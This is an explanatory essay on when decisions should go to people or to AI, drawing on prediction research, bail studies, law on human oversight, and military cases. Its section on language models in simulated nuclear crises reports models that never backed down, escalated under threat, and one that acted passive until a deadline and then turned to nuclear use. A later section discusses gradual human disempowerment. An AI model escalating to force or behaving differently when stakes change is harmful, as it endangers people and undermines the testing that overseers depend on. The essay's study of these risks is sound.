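Dividing cases between a person and an AI is worthwhile only if the person does better than the AI would on the cases they receive. Otherwise, letting the AI decide everything is simpler and more accurate. The argument for doing so predates modern AI and began with formulas a clerk could work out on paper.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing predictions that experts made using their own judgment with predictions made by putting the same facts into a formula, such as a points system. He found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which prisoners would stay out of jail on parole. The experts were not more accurate than the formula in any of them.

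One objection was that the contest between formulas and judgement is artificial, because a sensible expert would use both. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing that the need to choose is real. If a formula's prediction supports releasing a prisoner and the psychologist opposes it, the parole board can't follow both.

Later studies mostly agreed with the early ones. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl puts the number of studies at 136 and writes that at most 5 percent favoured the expert.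 So the results were close in about half of the comparisons or more, but when accuracy is nearly equal, the formula is still the better choice if it costs much less than the expert's time.

Formulas have two main advantages. One is consistency, since a formula gives the same answer to the same file every time. Suppose a parole officer has a decent rule of thumb. If she applied it perfectly evenly, her ratings would have a correlation of 0.40 with what prisoners go on to do, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But she is sometimes tired or distracted, and when she rates the same files twice, the two sets of ratings have a correlation of only 0.64. If these lapses are random, the accuracy of her actual ratings is

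0.40 × √0.64 = 0.32

She loses a fifth of her accuracy without holding a single mistaken belief about prisoners.

The other advantage of a formula is how it weights factors. Judges often say they consider many factors, but *Man and machine* cites an experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best described what 75.5 percent of participants did. A statistician can use past cases to estimate how much each factor should count. But applying the weights consistently seems to matter more than getting them exactly right. In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that even formulas with randomly chosen weights could beat experts, provided each factor counted in the right direction.

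### The broken leg

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his habits. If you know that he broke his leg this morning, you should ignore the formula. A broken leg is enough to keep him home, but it is too rare for the formula to include.

This exception is the best argument for keeping a person involved, but it is very easy to abuse. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. A caseworker knows a decisive fact in 10 of the 200 cases it gets wrong. If she overrules only those 10, the total rises to 810. Now suppose she also overrules 90 others on hunches no better than chance. The formula was right in about 73 of those and wrong in 17, so the total falls to about 754, well below the formula's 800.

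Overruling a formula's yes-or-no predictions helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. With a formula this accurate, she needs to be very selective. Researchers can measure whether real experts are selective enough, and the best place to do so has been US bail courts.

### The outcomes nobody sees

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. In many places the law requires them to consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss court or commit a crime if released. This makes bail unusually well suited to comparing judges with algorithms, because both are supposed to predict the same thing.

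But the data have a serious flaw, known as the selective-labels problem. Researchers can see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and record. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 get into trouble, and jails 40. An algorithm that uses only those three facts would release some of the 40 as well. The judge may have jailed them because of something she saw that isn't in the data, such as a gang tattoo, so the rate at which they would get into trouble could be 50 percent. If researchers assumed it was 20 percent, the rate among the defendants she released, the algorithm would look far better than it is.

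Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with much of this by relying on courts' roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges are more lenient than others. For example, two judges might each have 1,000 defendants. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 180 get into trouble, and the strict one releases 800, of whom 150 do. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 900 and jails the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 60 of those 100 were among the 180 who got into trouble, the remaining 800 include 120 who did, compared with 150 of the strict judge's 800. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the lenient judge released all 900.

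The method can't show what would happen to people whom even the most lenient judges jail. For those, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. These figures are upper estimates, and "crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

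According to *Man and machine*, the judges had particular trouble with risky defendants, releasing those with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. Strict judges jailed extra people from all levels of risk, not just the next most dangerous. In line with Meehl's argument about consistency, a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more evenly.

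A later analysis of the same data supports more limited delegation. According to *Man and machine*, Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges care about and estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm where they made such mistakes worked better than leaving every decision to them. Whether it was better to let the algorithm make every decision depended on how one weighed the different errors.

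Kleinberg's algorithm was built for research, and most courts that use risk scores have much simpler ones. *Psychological AI* argues that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, predicts no better than inexperienced online workers. Dressel and Farid had found roughly this in an experiment. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated it in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they tried. The gap was especially large when participants didn't learn after each answer whether they had been right. Real judges rarely get feedback that quickly, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people predict in practice.

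### When judges overrule the score

The bail simulations compare an algorithm with judges working alone. In many courts, though, judges see a score and can overrule it, so it matters whether they recognise cases where a fact the algorithm lacks makes its prediction wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The software rates defendants from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and recommends jailing those who score 6. Judges overruled it in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the people it recommended jailing and rejected 12 percent of its recommendations to release.

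A judge may overrule the software just because she prefers to release more people, which isn't a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Here misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. If a judge releases 85 percent of defendants, the judge's choices are compared with releasing the 85 percent whom the algorithm rates safest. The judge jailed some of those people, so the selective-labels problem arises again. To solve it, the researchers took all the defendants below a given score and looked at how misconduct varied between judges who released more and fewer of them. They then extended that pattern to a judge who would release them all. This works well if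 some judges already release nearly everyone below the score, which was often true in this city.

The judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points on average. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by overruling it at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

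Those successful judges were similar to the rest in age, politics and experience, and they overruled the software about as often and for similar-looking defendants. Fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, but the main difference seems to have been how they used information that the software lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff, for example about a threat to a victim. They were also more likely to jail low-risk people after a different defendant, released earlier, had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

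These results support Meehl's claims that decisive facts exist and that most people misjudge which facts are decisive. Letting only the best judges overrule the software would be difficult, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even after more than three years of cases. A court could instead teach all its judges which extra facts matter, or add those facts to the software.

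The judges might also have decided better in a different setting. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. A judge who asks no questions will miss most of the facts that a form leaves out. Longer hearings might help, but they would also expose judges to more irrelevant impressions.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

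The software did less well in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that uses a defendant's age and criminal history. The judge then either released the defendant on a signature, with nothing to pay, or demanded cash bail.

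Random assignment gives a neat way around the selective-labels problem. Let S be the number of people in each group who would behave well if released on a signature. Nobody knows S, but it should be about the same in both groups. Let R be the number whom the judge did release that way and who behaved well, which the researchers can count. The number who needlessly faced cash bail is then S − R, and the difference between the groups is

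(S − R with advice) − (S − R without advice) = R without advice − R with advice

The unknown S cancels out. The other kind of mistake, releasing someone who then gets into trouble, is visible in both groups anyway.

The advice made little difference. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases without seeing it and about 75 percent after seeing it, but made mistakes at the same rate either way. The score alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because using it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

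This result seems to conflict with the study of the 62 judges because the two studies measured different things. In Dane County the software recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County software may therefore rank defendants quite well and still produce worse decisions, because someone set its threshold for recommending cash bail too low. A court that adopts a tool as supplied gets its threshold as well as its ranking, so the trial is the better guide to what would happen if the court let the tool decide. However, the trial covers one county and one tool, and its data were interim. It also tells us little about whether advice helps in other fields, for which pooled experiments on people working with AI are better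 evidence.

### Which mistakes count?

Which party is more accurate depends on how much weight someone gives each kind of mistake. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a judge releases 120 people who get into trouble and needlessly jails 100. An algorithm releases 80 who get into trouble and needlessly jails 180. If both mistakes count equally, the judge's total is 220 and the algorithm's is 260, so the judge should decide. If a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless jailing, the judge's total is 460 and the algorithm's is 420, so the algorithm should decide. They tie if a harmful release is exactly twice as bad. As with the threshold for a biopsy, we can't tell from data alone which ratio is right.

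The two mistakes also differ in how easily the public can see them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, it may be in the news the next day. If she jails someone who would have gone quietly to work and come back for trial, nobody will ever know, and the defendant can't prove it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal soon after. Scrutiny pushed them towards the mistake that voters can't see, while misconduct barely changed.

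An algorithm doesn't worry about elections, which is a real point in its favour. But the officials who choose its threshold might.

### Which people bear the mistakes?

Accuracy can also differ between groups, and some kinds of fairness are mathematically incompatible. The table shows a made-up score that seems fair by one common standard, because 60 percent of the people it flags as high-risk in each group are later rearrested. It also flags 60 percent of the people in each group who will be rearrested.

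| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 20 | 8 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were flagged | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

A person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. The cause is the difference in rearrest rates. If b is the share of a group who are rearrested, v the share of flagged people who are, and t the share of rearrested people the score catches, then the share of harmless people flagged is

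t × (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − v) / v)

If v and t are the same for both groups and the score makes some mistakes, this share has to be higher in the group with the higher b. Developers can equalise the share, but then a flag will mean something different in each group. Replacing the algorithm with a judge makes this conflict harder to measure but doesn't remove it, because the same arithmetic applies to any imperfect way of sorting people.

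The rearrest rates may be misleading, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and police make more arrests where they patrol more. If officers patrol group A's neighbourhood twice as heavily, some of the gap in the table reflects policing rather than behaviour. An algorithm trained on arrests would then predict arrests accurately but crime inaccurately. *Man and machine* therefore gives more weight to studies of missed court dates, which depend less on where the police are.

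### Predicting is not the same as deciding justly

Bail decisions suit algorithms because the law bases them almost entirely on prediction. In sentencing, a judge also has to consider what punishment the crime deserves and whether it will deter others. Even if she could predict reoffending perfectly, she still wouldn't know how many years a robbery deserves. Young people tend to reoffend more, so youth raises their risk scores, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy.

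*Man and machine* reports Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing algorithm's advice partly according to defendants' age, marital status and employment, and tended to be lenient when they did. Some of this leniency may be mercy that the score couldn't reflect. But race also predicted the departures, with longer sentences for Black defendants, so discretion can also allow prejudice.

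Even in bail, a risk score doesn't show which action would help. A defendant with a 40 percent chance of missing court may need only a text reminder the day before. In the mid-Atlantic city, the better judges were much more likely to order drug treatment or counselling, and less likely to require money bail. An algorithm that only chooses between jail and release can't order treatment or send reminders, however well it predicts. Developers could build one that compares more options if they had data on what works.

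Another objection is that people shouldn't be jailed because of what similar people did. If ten defendants each have a 40 percent risk of getting into trouble, about four would do so, and jailing all ten to stop those four means also jailing six who would not. Judges who rely on experience do much the same thing less openly, so this objection applies to preventive jailing in general and gives only limited support to human judges. Some people also claim a right to a human decision, however accurate the alternative.

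### Driverless cars

Driverless cars avoid several of these problems. Nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, the outcomes can be observed, and a car must act too quickly for a person to approve each turn of the wheel. The company Waymo carries passengers on city streets in cars with no human driver, and it reports that these cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

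Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and conditions. The analysis also provides less evidence about deaths. Americans have roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about two over 200 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

Suppose several driverless cars enter a stretch of freeway that is closed for construction, and one tries to get around police cars that are holding back traffic. The cars hit nothing, and nobody is hurt. A regulator then has to decide whether to keep the cars off freeways, even though their average record is better than human drivers'.

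The closure is a broken-leg case. Almost any human driver who sees police cars blocking the road knows that the usual rules no longer apply. Such situations are so rare that they barely affect an average over many millions of miles, and a near miss doesn't add to the count of injury crashes. But a car that drives into a closed lane full of workers could kill several people, so a regulator has good reason to respond to a near miss before anyone is hurt.

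An average also doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. If one driver misreads a road closure, the next may well read it correctly. Driverless cars in one company's fleet run much the same software, so when one makes this mistake, others may make it at the same place that morning. The same could happen in court, because judges have different blind spots, but one algorithm used in every courtroom would misjudge the same kind of defendant everywhere. However, once a company finds a fix, it can correct the fault in its whole fleet, whereas human drivers can't all be corrected at once.

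Pulling the cars off the road has a downside too. If the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways as well as in cities, each passenger who switches to a human driver faces more risk. But if the cars drove most of their miles on city streets, their average safety record doesn't establish that they are safer on freeways. The regulator could therefore ban them only from freeways, where they had failed, and let them keep running in cities.

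## Keeping the final decision with a person

Many people want a person to have the final say on some decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. A common compromise lets AI do most of the work and has a person approve the result. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers are quickly making this "human in the loop" approach their default safeguard for government AI.

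Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals shows how little the person making the final decision may have left to do. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that uses the hearing transcript and the evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. A human referee then signs the ruling or revises it. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee still makes the decision in law, but a busy one has good reason to agree with the software, because revising takes more work than signing and leads the state to investigate the discrepancy.

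People defend keeping the final decision with a person for four different reasons: someone has to answer for mistakes, people deserve a hearing, some mistakes are too terrible to risk, and people could lose control of their institutions by handing over too many decisions. A more accurate AI would weaken some of these reasons and strengthen others.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the decision, and ask for a human to step in.

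The word "solely" does not let a bank avoid the rule by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. Under official guidance, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the German credit agency SCHUFA's argument that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

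Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine without adequate checking), reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. If software identifies someone remotely from their face, two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

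It also doesn't apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act exempts military systems.

### Someone to answer for mistakes

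If software wrongly denies someone's benefits, the claimant can't usefully hold the software responsible. More accurate AI won't change this, because even a very good system makes some mistakes, and the people it harms deserve an answer. But someone can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A car company, for example, is responsible for faulty brakes even though its employees don't approve each stop.

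Making the last person in the process responsible can also be unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. But Airbus already knew that sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, though this plane still had the old ones. The autopilot's certification also made it hard to find fault with the automation, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, whether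 or not a pilot can realistically understand the emergency in that time.

Elish's more recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver at the wheel was looking down. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

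Elish doesn't deny that the operators in these cases made mistakes, but she objects to blaming only them when engineers, managers and regulators had at least as much control. She also describes a case in which the operator wasn't blamed. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard, investigators had spent months on the causes and traced the error to the software. People seem to blame the operator most readily when a dramatic accident is in the news before anyone has investigated it.

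The argument therefore supports holding people responsible in proportion to what they could have known and changed. In Nevada, an official who gives referees five minutes per ruling has more control over the number of bad rulings than the referee who signs them.

### Someone who will listen

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one employee looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) takes this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as perhaps the most powerful case for such a right, though he goes on to reject the right.

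Huq's main objection is that human review also creates mistakes. Suppose software rejects 2,000 benefit claims, 200 of them wrongly, and that 100 of the wrongly rejected people and 360 of the 1,800 rightly rejected people appeal. A reviewer who recognises 80 percent of the wrongful rejections under appeal and mistakenly reverses 15 percent of the correct ones will fix 80 mistakes and make 54 new ones. If twice as many of the rightly rejected people appeal, the reviewer will make 108 new mistakes, and the total number of mistakes will rise from 200 to 228. Huq also expects wealth and education to influence who appeals.

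He points to American sentencing as a warning. In 2005 the Supreme Court let federal judges depart from guidelines that had worked like a simple formula. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

As with bail, the conclusion also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If refusing someone who needs housing is twice as bad as helping someone who doesn't qualify, fixing 80 wrongful refusals is worth making 108 new mistakes. Huq counts the harm from the second kind of mistake too, since money paid to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need.

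Huq is also unconvinced that human decisions are more dignified. A hurried official may dislike a claimant or discuss her failings in public, and some people would rather deal with a machine that doesn't judge them. Human officials don't always explain themselves, either. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns down most appeals without giving a reason. Huq suspects that the wish for a human to decide may be little more than a stylistic preference, which our children may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly predicts that the public may one day call for AI to make government decisions.

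Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He uses "well-calibrated" loosely, to mean that the system doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the industry's usual standards, not just that its stated confidence matches its results. Audits would look for faults across the whole system, and fixing a fault would help everyone affected by it, including people who would never have appealed.

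But audits can't replace hearing individual cases. An audit might find that a background check confuses 2 percent of applicants with someone else, but it may not identify them. Taylor could have said straight away that she was one of them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) therefore argues for giving individuals a right to challenge AI decisions as well as regulating the whole system. Having both seems better than choosing one.

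Technology has changed this argument since Huq wrote. The prediction tools of 2020 mostly took a fixed set of facts, so a claimant with an unusual explanation had no way to enter it. A language model can read her explanation, request a document and revise its answer. A claimant therefore no longer always needs a person in order to be heard, though the model may do this badly.

Some people will still want a human to hear them. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the case for replacing flawed humans with machines overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Huq partly agrees, since he thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical element. This large exception covers many decisions in court.

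The preference for a human decision-maker may also become a right even if the case for it doesn't satisfy Huq. Shany (2023) describes how lawmakers have justified new human rights through moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. But following public opinion can lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using software that was very good at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the people who then chose where to look found far fewer.

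### When a mistake can't be undone

Many people think a machine should never make a decision that could kill on a large scale, because nobody can undo a missile launch the way Nevada can correct a wrongful denial by paying the money later. If their argument is that people decide more accurately, it would fail for a machine that made fewer such mistakes than people, because requiring a person to decide would then lead to more deaths.

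However, nobody can show that a machine has reached that point for nuclear war. The strategy scholar James Johnson points out in an article for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that there are even fewer past cases to learn from than for other wars. He trusts human judgement more because people can improvise in new situations, although generals have no experience of fighting a nuclear war either.

A better reason for involving a person is that two checks can be safer than one. If a country launches only when the warning system reports an attack and a person approves the response, then

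P(launch on a false alarm) = P(false alarm) × P(person approves, given a false alarm)

Suppose the system raises one false alarm every ten years. If a person would approve a launch after 1 percent of those alarms, the country would launch by mistake about once every 1,000 years. But if people under pressure follow the machine half the time, a mistaken launch would happen about once every 20 years. Johnson cites research suggesting that people defer to machines more when a task is stressful and time is short, as in a nuclear alert.

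This argument applies even if the machine is more accurate than the person, as long as they don't always make the same mistakes. But the person may also block a justified response. Most people would accept that risk with nuclear weapons, but patients might die if a hospital delayed every urgent treatment until a doctor approved it. The argument therefore supports giving people a veto over a few irreversible acts, but not requiring a person to make every important decision.

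### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when the warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings to his superiors, who would advise the leadership. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. The satellite system was also new, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right; sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

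Petrov's scepticism also made statistical sense. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night was 1 in 100,000, the system was certain to detect one, and it raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. In 100,000 nights there would be one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so any alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. Engineers could have programmed a computer to make this calculation and wait for radar confirmation.

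The case shows that a person can catch a dangerous machine error by using facts the machine doesn't use. It doesn't show how often people do so, or whether a better machine would have made Petrov unnecessary. People also remember the story because it ended well. Less than four weeks earlier, a decision made entirely by people had killed all 269 people on board a Korean airliner. The plane had strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet officers ordered a fighter pilot to shoot it down.

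### What counts as control in war

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, in debates about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have never agreed on an exact definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential one with two conditions. First, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, for example by holding fire when a target surrenders. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for the result.

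By this definition, approving each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A ship's crew may have meaningful control of a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles if they understand its limits and switch it on only when no aircraft are near. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a list probably doesn't have meaningful control.

The list in that example is decision support. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates decision support from autonomous weapons because criticism of one often doesn't apply to the other. The paper describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, radar and social media posts, and alerts staff when something meets conditions they have set. It doesn't fire weapons, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect it. But it influences what a commander sees, much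 as a shortlist of treatments influences a doctor's choice.

International commitments are much vaguer than this. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can check whether the other complies. It also covers only the decision itself, so a country could use satellites like those that raised the alarm in 1983, or an AI that advised its president to launch, without violating it.

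Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

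Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak requirement, since even the referee who signs a ruling after five minutes is involved. Without a text, nobody can say which military decisions the agreement covers or what the person would have to do.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave in simulated crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them but no numbers ranking their severity. To simulate accidents,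 the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had been replaced.

In 21 games with 329 turns, no model ever gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. When threatened, the models escalated more often than they complied. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and Payne found no sign that a taboo on nuclear weapons restrained the models.

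Deadlines made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 percent with one. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive until a deadline meant it would lose, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A defence ministry that tested such a model only in open-ended scenarios could badly misjudge how it would act under a deadline.

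The experiment has serious limits. GPT-5.2's win rates come from only 12 games against other models. No people played under the same rules, so we can't tell whether human leaders would have been more restrained. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game to win. They played the leaders, whereas a real government would be more likely to use them as advisers. All three models now have more capable successors. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers compare them carefully with known patterns of human reasoning.

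A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises it as finding the models significantly more aggressive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. The 2026 study also explores whether asking in Japanese makes models more restrained, because of the cultural associations in Japanese training text. If the language of a question can change the advice, a commander should be wary of a single confident answer.

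These results are a good reason not to let current models decide on the use of force. They don't show that every future model will be too aggressive, and developers could probably train one to be more cautious. But it would be hard to know whether a model that was cautious in simulations would also be cautious in a real war.

### Many sensible delegations

Even if each decision to hand something over to AI is sensible, the combined result could be bad. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. People influence them by being needed, as well as by voting and shopping. For example, a government that depends on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep those people healthy and fairly content. That reason would be weaker if most of its revenue came from taxing AI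 companies' profits.

Competition drives the process. A company that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, even if the managers of both would prefer more oversight. The effects can also spread from the economy to politics, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people permanently unable to influence their own societies, even if no AI seizes power.

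More accurate AI strengthens this argument because it gives each organisation more reason to delegate. The argument is also the most speculative of the four. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness, because the same disruption could damage the companies and governments that pay for AI. People who saw their influence shrinking might also vote for limits on AI while they still could, although Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic pressure would make this difficult.

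Even if they are right, having a person sign each decision would do little to help. If every referee in Nevada signs what the software recommends, the state no longer depends on their judgement. People have influence when they can refuse and their refusal causes difficulty. In the past, a government that wanted to treat people unjustly needed thousands of officials to cooperate, and some of them would refuse or at least delay.

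Huq acknowledges a version of this point. Because machines make it easier for a state to use its power, requiring a person to decide adds a restraint. He thinks this might justify keeping a person in control of armed drones, if it led to fewer attacks without seriously harming the war effort. But he doubts that an individual right to a human decision would do much about concentrated power. People have privacy rights online, for example, but routinely give up their data for small rewards. He suggests breaking up large concentrations of power directly. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

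### Giving the person a real job

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and concludes that they have two flaws: people mostly can't do the checking the policies require, and the assurance that someone is checking makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software.

Green discusses Eric Loomis, who challenged the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores as long as they weren't the deciding factor. Leaving the final decision to judges made a disputed score acceptable without making it more accurate. Green also discusses Detroit, where the police chief said in 2020 that face recognition software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if officers used it alone. The police defended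 the software by saying that people checked the matches, but they had already arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match.

Green would move the main check earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it. This answers much of Elish's complaint, because the people who choose the system would have to explain their choice before an operator can be blamed. The process would be slow, though, and software that changes every few months might need a new review each time.

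A review before adoption can't deal with a case like Catherine Taylor's, so some people would still be needed to hear individual appeals. They should have the power to gather new facts, change the result, and make the agency correct the same mistake in other people's cases. Someone with a veto over an irreversible act needs evidence from a source other than the machine, as Petrov had from the radar. They also need to be safe from punishment for saying no. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

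Nevada could make its referees' decisions more than a formality without giving up most of the savings. If each ruling took an hour instead of five minutes, the state would still save two hours out of three. The referee could spend that hour reading the evidence and drafting a ruling before seeing the software's recommendation. The state could investigate a sample of the rulings where the referee and the software agreed, as well as those where they disagreed, so that disagreeing no longer brought extra scrutiny. If the state can't spare the hour, it should tell claimants that software decides most appeals and give them a quick way to reach a referee who has time to listen.

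## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

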